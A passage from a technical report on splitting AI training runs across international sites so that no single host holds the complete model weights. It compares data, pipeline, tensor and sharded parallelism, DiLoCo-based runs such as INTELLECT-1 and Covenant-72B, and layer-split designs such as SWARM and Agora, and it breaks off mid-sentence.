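# Splitting an AI training run across sites so that none holds the complete model weights

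## What a training run sends between machines, and what it means to deny a site the weights

A large AI model consists mainly of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts step by step until the model performs well. Anyone who has all the weights and the code that combines them can run the model, copy it and retrain it for other purposes. Training a frontier model takes thousands of accelerators, the specialised chips (usually graphics processors, or GPUs) that do the arithmetic. Developers have mostly kept these chips close together, but a training run can also span several data centres, or sites, that are far apart and have different owners.

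When several countries train one model together, each may still end up holding all of it. In cross-continent runs such as INTELLECT-1, every site kept a complete copy of the weights. To deny every site the complete model, the organisers would have to split it so that each site works on only a part, or seal the copies so that the host of the machines cannot read them.

### Proposals for joint custody

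Most proposals for multinational AI projects are about pooling chips, money and talent. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue for a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with real AI resources but too little scale to stay at the frontier alone. They expect distributed training to connect the members' data centres for pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from general data. They leave the founding members to choose whether to license the finished model, run it centrally or release it openly, and they do not specify any division of the weights. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey (2026) make a similar case for Sweden and other mid-sized economies in *Access is Not Safety*, and they also do not say who would hold which weights. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026) gives figures that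 explain the interest in pooling. At the start of 2026, Europe had computing capacity equal to about 123,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, scattered over clusters too small for frontier training, while the United States had the equivalent of roughly 1.4 million.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes an allied project, considers transferring the finished weights to licensed companies or public agencies in each participating country rather than withholding them.

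Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) comes closest to joint custody. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people.) The project's data centres would be in several founding countries, with half the capacity in the United States. The organisers would encrypt the weights and give each founding member a part, and unlocking them would require two-thirds of those members to act together. This is meant to stop the United States from seizing the model once it exists. Forethought proposes the arrangement only "if technically feasible" and does not explain how the weights would be divided during training. That omission matters because, although encrypting a stored file is routine, ordinary accelerators need the weights in readable form while they compute.

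The technical idea dates back to at least 2018, when Martic, Leike and colleagues proposed in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* that "each party holds a disjoint subset of the model's parameters", so that nobody can train or run the model without everyone's consent. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) named collaboration between state-backed institutes as a possible use and noted that little work on the method existed.

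### One training step

A language model is a stack of layers, each made up mostly of large tables of weights (matrices). Training repeats the same cycle many thousands of times.

In the forward pass, a batch of text enters the first layer as lists of numbers. Each layer multiplies its input by its weights and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. The last layer outputs a prediction, usually of the next token (a word or a piece of one). A formula then compares the prediction with the real text to produce a single number, the loss, which is large when the prediction is bad.

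The backward pass runs through the layers in reverse and calculates how a small change in each weight or activation would change the loss. Each such rate of change is a gradient. Every layer computes gradients for its own weights, which it uses to update them, and gradients for the activations it received, which the layer below uses to continue the pass. The difference between these two kinds of gradient matters for what machines send each other.

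The optimizer then changes the weights. In the simplest version, stochastic gradient descent, Chahal, Grover and Dey (2018), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide On Distributed Training of Deep Neural Networks*, write the update as

w(t+1) = w(t) − η · (1/n) · Σ ∇l(x, w(t)).

Here w(t) is the weights at step t, n is the number of examples in the batch, and ∇l(x, w(t)) is the gradient of the loss on example x. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Common optimizers such as Adam also keep running averages of each weight's past gradients and of their squares, which are called the optimizer state. A developer needs the optimizer state along with the weights to resume an interrupted run, but someone who only wants to use the model needs only the weights.

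A whole model has one gradient value for each weight, however little text the batch contains. The number of activations at any one point in the stack grows with the amount of text and the width of the layer, but not with the number of layers.

### Four ways to divide the work

Suppose a model has eight layers and its developer has four machines.

Data parallelism gives every machine the whole model. Each of the four holds layers 1 to 8 and processes a quarter of the batch, so each computes different weight gradients, which the machines must average before they update. They use an all-reduce, which gives every machine the sum or average of all their values. In the ring version that Chahal and colleagues describe, each machine cuts its gradients into four chunks and passes one chunk per turn to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers. After three turns each machine has one finished chunk,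 and in three more turns they pass the finished chunks round until every machine has all four. Each machine sends six chunks in total, or one and a half times the size of the model. As the number of machines grows, this approaches twice the model's size. Every machine then applies the same update, so the copies remain identical.

Pipeline parallelism gives each machine a stage, meaning a group of consecutive layers. Machine 1 holds layers 1 and 2, machine 2 holds layers 3 and 4, and so on up to machine 4. Each machine sends its activations to the next. Machine 4 computes the loss, and the machines then pass the gradients of the activations back along the same route. Martic and colleagues describe a two-party version in which Alice holds the first layer and sends activations to Bob, who holds all the other layers and sends gradients back. Neither needs the other's weights. To keep all the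 machines busy, developers split the batch into microbatches, so that machine 1 can start on the next microbatch while machine 2 works on the previous one. In the four-machine example, each microbatch requires three transfers forward and three back, each between only two machines.

Tensor parallelism splits each layer across machines. In the example, each of the four machines holds a quarter of each matrix in all eight layers and computes a partial result. The machines must combine these results with an all-reduce before the calculation can continue. According to *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025), each layer of a transformer, the standard design for language models, needs four all-reduces. The eight layers therefore need 32 for each microbatch, and each one involves all four machines.

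Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models. Layers in such a model contain several alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router picks one or a few of them for each token. If each of the eight layers has four experts, machine 1 can hold the first expert of every layer, machine 2 the second, and so on. All four machines usually hold copies of the remaining weights, including the router. In each layer, a token's activations travel to the machines that hold its chosen experts and the results travel back, so the pattern of traffic changes with the text.

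Large runs combine these methods. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 GPUs using tensor, pipeline and data parallelism, plus a method that divides long texts, according to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) in *Agora*. Engineers put the heaviest traffic on the fastest links, so they usually use tensor parallelism inside a node (one machine with several accelerators) and pipeline parallelism between nodes.

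Only the division of the model between sites determines whether one of them holds the complete weights. A host with thousands of GPUs may spread a model across them so that each chip holds only a small part, but the host still has every weight. The two levels are easy to confuse in the case of Agora, a system for training over the internet on contributors' own GPUs. Its project page, Pluralis Research's *Agora*, describes a split in which no single GPU has to hold the full model. The stronger statement by Avraham and colleagues, that no single party ever possesses the full weights, is the one that would matter to a country.

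### Bandwidth and round-trip time

Bandwidth is the amount of data a link carries per second. Round-trip time is the time a signal takes to reach another site and return. An operator can buy more bandwidth by adding fibre and better equipment, but distance sets a minimum round-trip time. Light in glass fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a round trip between sites 5,000 kilometres apart takes at least 50 milliseconds.

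Inside a data centre, neither bandwidth nor delay is much of an obstacle. Pluralis Research puts the links there at 400 gigabits to 3.2 terabits per second, and delays are a few microseconds. Pluralis's contributors have internet connections of 200 megabits to 1 gigabit per second, with round trips of tens to hundreds of milliseconds. Governments that joined their data centres would presumably lease better lines than households, at tens of gigabits per second or more, and could build faster ones. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a plan for a 10-gigawatt run on 23 sites along 4,800 kilometres of fibre. The plan uses data parallelism across sites, so it would pool their electricity but give every site the complete weights.

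Low bandwidth mainly slows large transfers. Avraham and colleagues estimate that one all-reduce of the gradients of a multi-billion-parameter model would take tens of minutes over a home connection of a few hundred megabits per second, while a whole training step in a data centre takes less than a second. Long round trips delay every transfer, so they matter most when transfers are frequent. If the four machines of the example stood 5,000 kilometres apart, each all-reduce in tensor parallelism would take at least one crossing of 25 milliseconds, even with unlimited bandwidth. The 32 all-reduces would therefore add up to at least 0.8 seconds per microbatch, and a hundred-layer model would need at least 10 seconds. In pipeline parallelism, the number of crossings depends on the number of sites, so the six crossings take 150 milliseconds whether the model has eight layers or a hundred, and the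 machines can work on other microbatches meanwhile.

Engineers who study links between data centres rank the methods the same way. *CrossPipe* (2025) concludes that tensor and expert parallelism communicate too often or send too much data at every layer, and names pipeline and data parallelism as the main candidates. *HybridEP* (2025), which tries to extend expert parallelism across data centres, reports that expert parallelism runs almost only in high-performance clusters. Since data parallelism gives every site the full model, pipeline parallelism is the natural starting point for a split meant to keep any site from holding all the weights.

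### Four conditions for denying a site the weights

"No site has the whole model" can mean several things, and a scheme may be sound in one sense and useless in another. A weight-denying partition in the strict sense meets four conditions:

- (a) No site stores all the parameters at one time.
- (b) No site sees all the parameters pass through its machines over the course of the run.
- (c) No operator or store holds every part.
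- (d) No site can cheaply rebuild the rest of the model from its own part.

A site here means everything under one host's physical control, however many nodes that is. The conditions do not cover collusion between hosts. In a four-way split, three hosts who pooled their parts would be missing only the fourth part, so members would have to decide in advance how many colluding hosts the split should withstand.

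An inspector could check condition (a) from a snapshot of memory and disks, but condition (b) concerns the whole history of the run. If the organisers move a site from one stage to another, perhaps to replace a failed machine elsewhere, its host can keep a copy of each stage it has served. Copies from different dates do not fit together perfectly, because training has changed the weights in between, but the mismatch is likely to be small late in a run, when the weights change slowly. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repeatedly transforms the parts during the run, designed to make parts from different moments incompatible.

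Condition (c) concerns the operator, the party that organises the run and provides its coordinating services, rather than the hosts. Long runs save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and optimizer state from which training can resume after a failure. If all the parts of a checkpoint go to one store, whoever controls that store has the model, even if no training site holds all the weights. In the Agora run, services hosted by Pluralis itself saved the checkpoints. Encrypted shares of the kind Forethought proposes would help most with stored files like these.

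Condition (d) is a matter of degree. Martic and colleagues call the task of recovering a model from part of it "model completion". They measure its difficulty by dividing the training needed to reach a given performance from that part by the training needed to reach it from scratch. A ratio of 1 means that having the part saves no training, and 0.1 means that it saves nine-tenths. They assume that the attacker has everything except the missing parameters, including all the training data. Any measured ratio is only an upper bound, since somebody may find a faster way to retrain. The absolute cost also matters, because a tenth of a billion-dollar run is still a hundred million dollars, which would deter most companies but not necessarily a government.

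### Sharded data parallelism

Fully sharded data parallelism, called FSDP in the PyTorch software library and ZeRO-3 in DeepSpeed, is a widely used method that does not deny sites the weights, although it resembles a partition that does. It saves memory by storing only 1/N of the weights, gradients and optimizer state on each of N devices, whereas ordinary data parallelism stores a full copy on every device. In the example, each machine would permanently store a quarter of every layer, much as it would under tensor parallelism.

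In the training cycle that *SimpleFSDP* (2024) and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describe, each device collects the missing pieces of a layer from the others just before it needs them, runs the complete layer on its own share of the data, discards the borrowed pieces, and moves on to the next layer. In the backward pass, it collects every layer again. The devices then average their weight gradients, and each keeps the part for the weights it stores. By the end of one step, every machine in the example has had all eight layers in its memory twice, though never all at once.

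If each machine stood at a different site, the arrangement would meet condition (a) and fail condition (b). The host runs the software that discards each layer on its own hardware, so it could instead save each layer to disk as it arrived, without breaking any encryption or retraining the model. One training step would be enough to collect every layer, and a host that waited for the last step would get the finished model. A model of 8.6 billion parameters, the size that Agora trained, takes up about 17 gigabytes at two bytes per weight and fits on a memory stick.

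Sharding across sites would also send more data over the network than keeping a full copy of the model on each machine. Each of the four machines would send about 2.25 times the size of the model in every step, because the weights have to be collected twice and the gradients exchanged once. With full copies and a ring all-reduce, each machine sends about 1.5 times the size of the model.

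## A full copy at every site: DiLoCo and the INTELLECT-1 run

Sites that each keep a full copy of the model can skip the exchange on most training steps. Each site can train its own copy for half an hour, average its changes with those of the others, and continue. The links are idle most of the time, so fairly ordinary internet connections are enough. Distance hardly matters, because a round trip of a few tenths of a second is negligible next to an exchange that takes minutes.

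Keeping a full copy of the model at every site is the best-tested way to train one model across continents. Developers had used it to train a 10-billion-parameter model by the end of 2024 and a 72-billion-parameter model by 2026, over links much slower than the ones governments could lease. Each site runs a complete training job with largely standard software, and if one site drops out, the others continue. An alliance willing to let every member have the finished model would have little reason to choose a more complicated design.

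### DiLoCo step by step

Most such runs use DiLoCo (short for Distributed Low-Communication training) or a descendant of it. Douillard and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, building on earlier work in which machines took several training steps alone before they averaged their weights. In a run with k sites, all of them begin a round with identical weights, w(t−1). The index t counts rounds here, and each round contains H ordinary training steps. A round then goes as follows:

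1. Each site trains its copy for H steps on its own share of the data, using AdamW, a common variant of the Adam optimizer. Site i finishes with weights wᵢ(t), which differ from site to site.
2. Each site subtracts its new weights from the old ones to get its pseudo-gradient: Δᵢ(t) = w(t−1) − wᵢ(t).
3. The sites average their pseudo-gradients in an all-reduce: Δ(t) = (1/k) · Σ Δᵢ(t).
4. Every site feeds the average to a second, "outer" optimizer, which produces the common weights for the next round: w(t) = OuterOpt(w(t−1), Δ(t)).

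The outer optimizer is stochastic gradient descent with Nesterov momentum. Momentum means that each update also includes a fading sum of the earlier ones, v. In its usual form the rule is

v(t) = μ · v(t−1) + Δ(t)

w(t) = w(t−1) − α · (Δ(t) + μ · v(t)),

where α is the outer learning rate and μ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old updates fade.

Suppose one weight starts a round at 1.00 and four sites move it to 0.90, 0.94, 0.86 and 0.98. Their pseudo-gradients are 0.10, 0.06, 0.14 and 0.02, which average 0.08. With α = 1 and no momentum, the new value is 0.92, the average of the four sites' values. With momentum, the weight moves further if earlier rounds pushed it in the same direction. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that momentum gave much better models than plain averaging.

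The sites now exchange data once every H steps, so total traffic falls by a factor of H. The original experiments went up to H = 500 with only a small loss of performance, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Some loss is expected because DiLoCo is not mathematically equivalent to ordinary training. Ordinary data parallelism combines the results from all sites after every step, whereas DiLoCo updates each copy using only its own site's data until the end of the round, so the copies drift apart.

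Training becomes less efficient as the number of copies grows. Drawing on experiments by Charles and colleagues, Epoch AI estimates that going from one copy to eight is equivalent to training with 1.5 times less compute. A simple extrapolation to 10,000 copies gives a factor of six. By the same rule, the factor for four copies would be about 1.3. This is the relevant figure for a handful of countries, since each national site would run one copy even if it had many thousands of chips.

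### Streaming and Decoupled DiLoCo

The original method reduces total traffic but not the peak. At the end of a round, every site sends an update as large as the model, and its accelerators wait until the exchange finishes. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, divides the weights into fragments and exchanges them at different times, so only a small part of the model is in transit at once. The sites keep training while a fragment travels and apply the averaged result a few steps later. They also round each value in the update to 4 bits, instead of the 16 or 32 used without compression. According to Epoch AI, Streaming DiLoCo puts about 100 times less load on the link than plain data parallelism.

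These fragments only determine when each part of the model is exchanged. Every site always holds all of them, because it needs the whole model for each local step.

Few bits per value are enough because training already averages over a lot of noise. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, tested how few by simulating four sites that exchanged updates with a central hub over long-haul fibre. A very small, 22,000-parameter model needed about 5 bits per value. Its final loss rose by about 0.8 percent (within the margin of error) when sites missed 2 percent of the rounds, and by 2.4 percent when they missed 10 percent. Rounding to 4 bits was harmless in long runs only if the hub applied each update in exactly the rounded form that the sites received. Otherwise the copies drifted apart, and after 640 rounds the loss was 86 percent higher than over a perfect link. A 70-million-parameter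 language model tolerated even 1 bit per value, but only in early training, so the requirement for a large model near the end of its run remains unknown.

Reddy's simulation also suggests that bandwidth would do little to constrain full copies on dedicated lines. In the simulation, one wavelength of light on a 1,000-kilometre fibre carried 158 billion values per second at 5 bits per value. Sending the update for a trillion-parameter model at that rate would take about six seconds, and a fibre carries many wavelengths.

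Streaming DiLoCo still makes the sites wait for one another, so one slow or broken site can hold up all the others. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo removes this dependence. Each group of chips, called a learner, trains its own copy at its own pace and never waits. A separate program, the syncer, collects one fragment at a time from the learners that are ready, averages it, takes the outer step and sends the result back. The syncer needs a minimum number of learners to proceed, which Douillard, Rush and colleagues usually set to one. If there is time to spare, it waits briefly for more learners. When averaging, it gives more weight to learners that have processed more text since the last exchange. In the experiments, the model had 24 fragments and the system exchanged one at each step, so each fragment was exchanged every 24 steps.

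The main test trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens with eight learners. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated the failures that would occur in a cluster of 1.2 million chips if each chip failed once a year, or about one failure every half minute. The learners spent 88 percent of their time on useful work, compared with 58 percent for a data-parallel system that could shrink and regrow around failures. Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks and 58.6 on image benchmarks, against 69.7 and 59.4 for data parallelism, and needed roughly a hundredth of the bandwidth. The two methods also performed about equally well at 2 and 9 billion parameters. These results look better than the 1.5-fold penalty above, although benchmark averages are a coarse measure and could hide a modest loss of efficiency.

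Another of the team's experiments is relevant to countries that would pool mismatched equipment. Eight learners ran on two types of Google's TPU chips, and the slowest was 18 percent slower than the fastest before the researchers added further random variation. When the syncer waited for all eight, the learners did useful work 84 percent of the time. When it waited for only one, they were never idle, but the average text score fell from 54.4 to 51.4 and the image score from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding the short wait for late learners brought the scores back up to 55.3 and 37.0 without any idle time.

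Decoupled DiLoCo gives the complete weights to every learner and to the syncer, which keeps the official version of the model and the outer optimizer's state. A learner that returns after a long failure copies its state from another learner. If the learners were national sites, every site would have the complete model, and so would whoever ran the syncer.

### The INTELLECT-1 run

Prime Intellect, a company that pools computing power from many owners, ran the best-known test of DiLoCo on real intercontinental links. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company trained a 10-billion-parameter language model on a trillion tokens between 10 October and 22 November 2024. Thirty independent contributors lent machines. The run began with four nodes and grew to 14, each with eight H100 GPUs, for a peak of 112 GPUs. The nodes were in up to eight data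 centres in North America, Europe and Asia.

The connections between nodes offered 500 megabits to 4 gigabits per second, about a thousandth of what the best data-centre networks provide. Each node took 100 local steps, which lasted 38 minutes, and then joined a ring all-reduce. The team cautiously chose 100 steps, well below the 500 that earlier work had tried. Before sending the pseudo-gradient, the software rounded each value to 8 bits. It divided the range within six standard deviations of the average into 256 equal intervals and sent only the number of the interval containing each value. The nodes added the values at full 32-bit precision so that rounding errors would not build up along the ring. Exchanging once every 100 steps with a quarter of the bits reduced traffic by a factor of 400.

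Jaghouar and colleagues measured how long the exchange took for three groups of nodes:

| Location of the nodes | Median time for one exchange | Compute utilization |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 seconds | 95.7% |
| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 85.6% |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 469 seconds | 83.0% |

Compute utilization is the 38 minutes of training divided by the 38 minutes plus the exchange. For the worldwide group, that is 2,280 seconds out of 2,749, or about 83%. Ordinary data parallelism would have been impractical on the same links, because the nodes would have had to exchange 32-bit gradients after every 23-second step, and each exchange would have taken about half an hour at the speed of the worldwide ring.

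The update was about 10 gigabytes, and in a ring each node sends up to twice that amount. The median times therefore imply average speeds of at most 1.6 gigabits per second within the United States and 0.35 worldwide. Distance only partly explained the low speeds. A ring is only as fast as its slowest link, and the team found that a fast connection could become slow for no apparent reason. Some worldwide exchanges took twice as long as the median. The software measured the links continuously and rearranged the ring to make its slowest link as fast as possible. The private network software that connected the nodes also became a bottleneck, particularly between continents. Better software would probably have shortened the exchanges over the same connections.

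The INTELLECT-1 run provides almost no evidence about whether training can tolerate long network round trips. Each exchange was one bulk transfer lasting minutes, so delays of a fraction of a second made little difference. A method that sends messages back and forth within every training step would need a different test.

INTELLECT-1 performed reasonably for its size and training budget. It scored 37.5 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25 percent. Meta's LLaMA-7B, which also trained on a trillion tokens but in one place, scored 35.1, and LLaMA-13B scored 46.9. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, INTELLECT-1 scored lower than both. The models used different training data, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of training across sites. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 was about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from the same period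 with similar training compute, and concludes that the loss of capability from techniques of this kind looks modest.

### What each INTELLECT-1 node held

Every node had the complete model. Jaghouar and colleagues say that the model state "is replicated across all nodes without complex sharding schemes". Within each node, the software sharded the weights across eight GPUs, all controlled by the same host. Each node also kept a second copy of the weights, from the start of the round, in its ordinary memory because it needed them to compute the pseudo-gradient at the end.

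A node that joined partway through downloaded a full checkpoint directly from an active node. This took 30 to 60 minutes, and the other nodes usually paused until the download finished. The checkpoint included the optimizer state as well as the weights, so the new node had everything needed to continue the training alone. The nodes communicated over an encrypted private network, which protected the data from outsiders but not from the nodes' hosts.

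None of this was a problem for Prime Intellect, which wanted an open model. It published the final weights, intermediate checkpoints and training software, according to its *INTELLECT-1 Release*. An alliance could use the same software without publishing anything, but every member would still have the model. A government that left in the fifth week would keep the weights and optimizer state from the last exchange and could continue training on its own chips. This design fails the first of the four conditions for denying a site the weights, so how much a site could rebuild from its part is irrelevant.

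### Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B was the largest run of this kind that its developers knew of by early 2026. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens with help from at least 70 participants. Prime Intellect had approved its contributors in advance, but here anyone with suitable hardware could join through a blockchain that paid for useful work. Each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs. On average, about 17 participants contributed to each round, out of a maximum of 20.

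The run used SparseLoCo, a version of DiLoCo that sends only the largest changes. At the end of each round, site i computes its pseudo-gradient Δᵢ as before and then

Sᵢ = Q(Top-k(β · eᵢ + Δᵢ))

eᵢ(new) = β · eᵢ + Δᵢ − Sᵢ.

Sᵢ is the compressed update that the site sends. Top-k keeps the k largest values in each block and sets the rest to zero, and Q rounds the kept values to a few bits. The site stores whatever it does not send in eᵢ, which it multiplies by β (0.95) and adds to the next update. A small change that persists from round to round therefore builds up until it is large enough to send. Covenant-72B kept 64 values out of every 4,096. Each took 2 bits for its size and 12 bits for its position, for a total of 896 bits per block, compared with 131,072 at full precision. This reduces the data sent by a factor of 146, in addition to the reduction from exchanging only once every 30 steps.

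Each round had 20 minutes of training and an average of 70 seconds of communication, so compute utilization was 94.5 percent. The exchange took much less time than INTELLECT-1's, although the model was seven times the size. Lidin and colleagues report this for links limited to 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads, but those speeds are hard to reconcile with the 70 seconds. A compressed update for 72 billion parameters is about 2 gigabytes. Uploading it at 110 megabits per second would take more than two minutes, and downloading the updates of 19 other participants at 500 megabits per second would take ten. The reported time would be about right if the limits were in megabytes per second, which would make the links eight times as fast. The run is therefore stronger evidence that such training works over connections of a few gigabits per second than over household ones.

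Covenant-72B scored close to models of similar size trained in single clusters. It got 67.1 percent on MMLU, compared with 65.6 for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on almost twice as many tokens, and 65.5 for LLM360's K2, which has 65 billion parameters. It did somewhat worse than both on HellaSwag. The data and training recipes differed here too, and LLaMA-2 dates from 2023. Not every large model trained over the internet has done as well. In the same tests, a checkpoint of Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model trained on 1.2 trillion tokens with another low-communication method, scored 24.2 percent on MMLU, no better than guessing.

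Each participant in Covenant-72B held a full copy of the model, split only across its own GPUs. The validator, the service that decided which updates to accept, also needed a complete working model, because it measured how much each update improved the model's predictions. Participants left their updates in online storage where the others could fetch them. Anyone with one complete copy of the weights could have kept it current by collecting the accepted updates, without doing any training. A project that wanted secrecy would therefore need to protect the update traffic as much as the weights. Secrecy did not matter for this run, because Covenant AI published the checkpoints under an open licence.

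### Comparison with frontier training

Researchers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it uses. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. This gives 6 × 10²² FLOP for INTELLECT-1, the figure that Epoch AI uses, and about 4.8 × 10²³ for Covenant-72B. Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took around 5 × 10²⁶, judging by Epoch AI's statement that a run of 5 × 10²⁸ would be 100 times larger. That is about 8,000 times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 and 1,000 times as much as Covenant-72B. Frontier runs were growing about fivefold a year at the end of 2025, so the gap between these two runs and the largest models of late 2026 is probably greater.

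Decentralized runs have grown faster than that, by about 20 times a year since 2020. Epoch AI calculates that they would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued, but does not expect this to happen this decade. It has more doubts about the supply of chips than about the method. The most powerful active network it found, which trained Covenant-72B, had about a three-hundredth of the throughput of a frontier data centre. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, and the Bitcoin network suggest that such networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger. Epoch AI considers frontier-scale training over the internet technically feasible, because developers have not yet combined all the available ways to save bandwidth.

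The limit on chips applies differently to governments, because they would not have to recruit volunteers. They would be joining a few large data centres, each of which could train a frontier-sized model on its own, only more slowly. DiLoCo suits this case better than a crowd of small contributors, since its penalty grows with the number of copies. Douillard, Rush and colleagues also find that it compares better with ordinary training as models get larger. Their largest direct comparison was at 9 billion parameters, though, and nobody can be sure the trend holds for models a hundred times that size. Even so, the case for full copies at frontier scale rests on extending a method that has worked at every size from 2 to 72 billion parameters.

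### Which lessons carry over to a split model

Planners of a split model can learn from INTELLECT-1 how public links behave over long distances. Speeds varied a great deal, a few slow connections determined the pace, and network software written for data centres coped badly. These problems would slow a split model more, because it would use the links at every step. When a worldwide exchange in INTELLECT-1 took twice the median time, the round lasted 54 minutes instead of the usual 46. But if a link between two stages of a split model were already the bottleneck, halving its speed would halve the speed of the whole run.

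Countries could avoid some of the variation by leasing lines. In November 2026, *Hitchhiker's guide to training on compute islands*, from the company Core Automation, described a run between clusters about 9,000 miles (14,500 kilometres) apart, joined by a 25-gigabit-per-second link. At full speed, such a link would carry an update the size of INTELLECT-1's in about three seconds. A signal's round trip over that distance would still take at least 145 milliseconds.

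A split run could also use INTELLECT-1's failure signals and checkpoints. INTELLECT-1's nodes sent a signal every two seconds, and the system removed any node that had been silent for six. The remaining nodes usually continued training, but when four of the 12 disappeared at once, training became unstable and the team went back to a checkpoint. Jaghouar and colleagues point out that data parallelism tolerates failures unusually well, because an all-reduce works with any number of participants and any node can take the place of any other. If a site drops out of a split run, some of the model's layers go with it, and no other site can train until someone restores those layers. The organisers would therefore need a second holder for each part, preferably under the same government, or a store of checkpoints that they trusted.

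Sites cannot synchronize this rarely if each holds only some of the layers. A site can take 100 steps alone only if it can compute the loss and send gradients back through every layer, which requires the whole model. Otherwise, it depends on its neighbours for every microbatch.

Splitting the model into stages would also have meant sending far more data. INTELLECT-1 had 42 layers with a width of 4,096, according to Prime Intellect, so each token would have required sending 4,096 activations forward across each boundary between stages and as many gradients back. At two bytes per value, a trillion tokens add up to about 8 petabytes in each direction. In the actual run, a node that took part from start to finish would have sent about 19 terabytes, over 400 times less. A split model also can't directly use SparseLoCo's method of saving the unsent part of an update for later rounds. That method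 works because the same weights are updated again in the next round, whereas activations are only useful while the text that produced them is being processed.

DiLoCo could still be used within a split run. Two sites that held the same layers could train them separately and average only those layers from time to time, while each continued to exchange activations at every step with the sites holding adjacent layers. Some mixture-of-experts designs let a site train alone with only some of the experts.

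## Splitting the model by layers and compressing the traffic

Two groups of researchers have argued that sites can train a model split by layers over ordinary internet connections, even though they must exchange data for every microbatch. Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues wanted to train large models on cheap, unreliable machines, and showed in *SWARM Parallelism* (2023) that a split by layers needs less bandwidth than one might expect. Pluralis Research, the developer of Agora, has since found a way to compress the traffic about a hundredfold. The company also presents the split as a way to prevent any participant from holding the complete weights, which was not SWARM's purpose.

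### What crosses the boundary between two stages

Neighbouring stages in a pipeline exchange only activations and the gradients of those activations. Each stage needs nothing else from other stages to compute the gradients for its own weights, so training does not require sending weights, weight gradients or optimizer state to another site.

A split by layers therefore meets condition (a), that no site stores all the weights at one time. It also meets condition (b), that no site sees all the weights over the course of the run, as long as each site keeps the same layers throughout.

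Agora adds separate programs called trainers, which hold no weights, to carry data between workers that each hold one copy of one stage. A trainer sends a microbatch to a worker in the first stage, passes the resulting activations to a worker in the second stage, and continues through to the last stage, which computes the loss. It then carries the gradients back along the same route. As Avraham and colleagues point out, the only participants that see the whole pipeline have none of the weights. But trainers see what enters and leaves every stage, and someone could use records of this data to train a substitute for a stage they lack. Members of an alliance would have to agree on who runs the trainers.

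### The square-cube law and SWARM

Ryabinin and colleagues base their case on what they call the square-cube law. In their simplified pipeline, each stage multiplies two n × n matrices and sends the result to the next stage. The multiplication takes time proportional to n³, while the result contains only n² numbers. Doubling n multiplies the computation by eight and the traffic by four, so each stage has twice as much time to send each number.

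Transformers scale similarly. In a model of width d, most of the computation per token grows with d², but the data sent per token grows only with d. Putting more layers in each stage adds computation without adding traffic. Avraham and colleagues argue that latency is also easier to handle in large models, because a round trip between two sites takes the same time for any model and can more easily overlap with a large model's longer computations.

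The law relates traffic to computation on a fixed amount of hardware. A national site with thousands of accelerators working on one stage would process text much faster than a single contributor, and its traffic would rise in proportion. As models grow, the site's link becomes cheaper relative to its chips, but it must still carry more data in total than a single contributor's link.

SWARM's other contribution was a way to cope with unreliable machines. Several machines hold copies of each stage, and trainers send each microbatch to one of them, favouring the faster ones. If a machine fails, the trainers use another with the same stage. A new machine downloads the current weights of its stage from the others. Ryabinin and colleagues used this design, with 8-bit compression, to train a language model on low-power GPUs with less than 200 megabits per second of bandwidth. The model had only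 1 billion weights but reused many of them in several layers, so training it took about as much computation as training a model with 13 billion.

SWARM also moves machines from one stage to another when a stage falls behind, which breaks condition (b). An alliance using this design would have to disable the feature or let each government move machines only among the stages it already holds.

### 671 megabits per microbatch

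The model in the Agora run had a width of 5,120, and each microbatch was a sequence of 4,096 tokens. In 32-bit numbers, the activations at one boundary come to

4,096 × 5,120 × 32 bits ≈ 671 megabits.

At 200 megabits per second, the minimum that Pluralis required of its contributors, this would take 3.4 seconds. The gradients that return in the backward pass are just as large. A typical contributor's GPU needed only about 0.3 seconds to compute its part of a microbatch, so it would have spent most of its time waiting. (A leased line of 10 gigabits per second would carry the same data in 0.07 seconds, so governments might manage without compression.)

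The compression methods that work for full copies don't solve this problem. In DiLoCo runs, later updates can make up for rounding errors and omitted values, but errors in activations pass through every later layer. Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Protocol Models* that errors introduced at each boundary can grow exponentially with the number of layers if the weights and activations are large enough. They also tried three standard methods on an eight-layer model: sending only the largest values, approximating the activations with smaller matrices, and rounding. The first two failed to train the model at 100-fold compression. Rounding, which can shrink a 16-bit number at most 16-fold, also failed.

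### Subspace networks

Pluralis's solution, subspace networks, changes the model so that its activations need fewer numbers to describe them. It relies on the way transformer layers pass on their results. Each layer has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Both end by multiplying their results by a matrix called an output projection and adding the product to a running total, the residual stream. After layer l, the residual stream is

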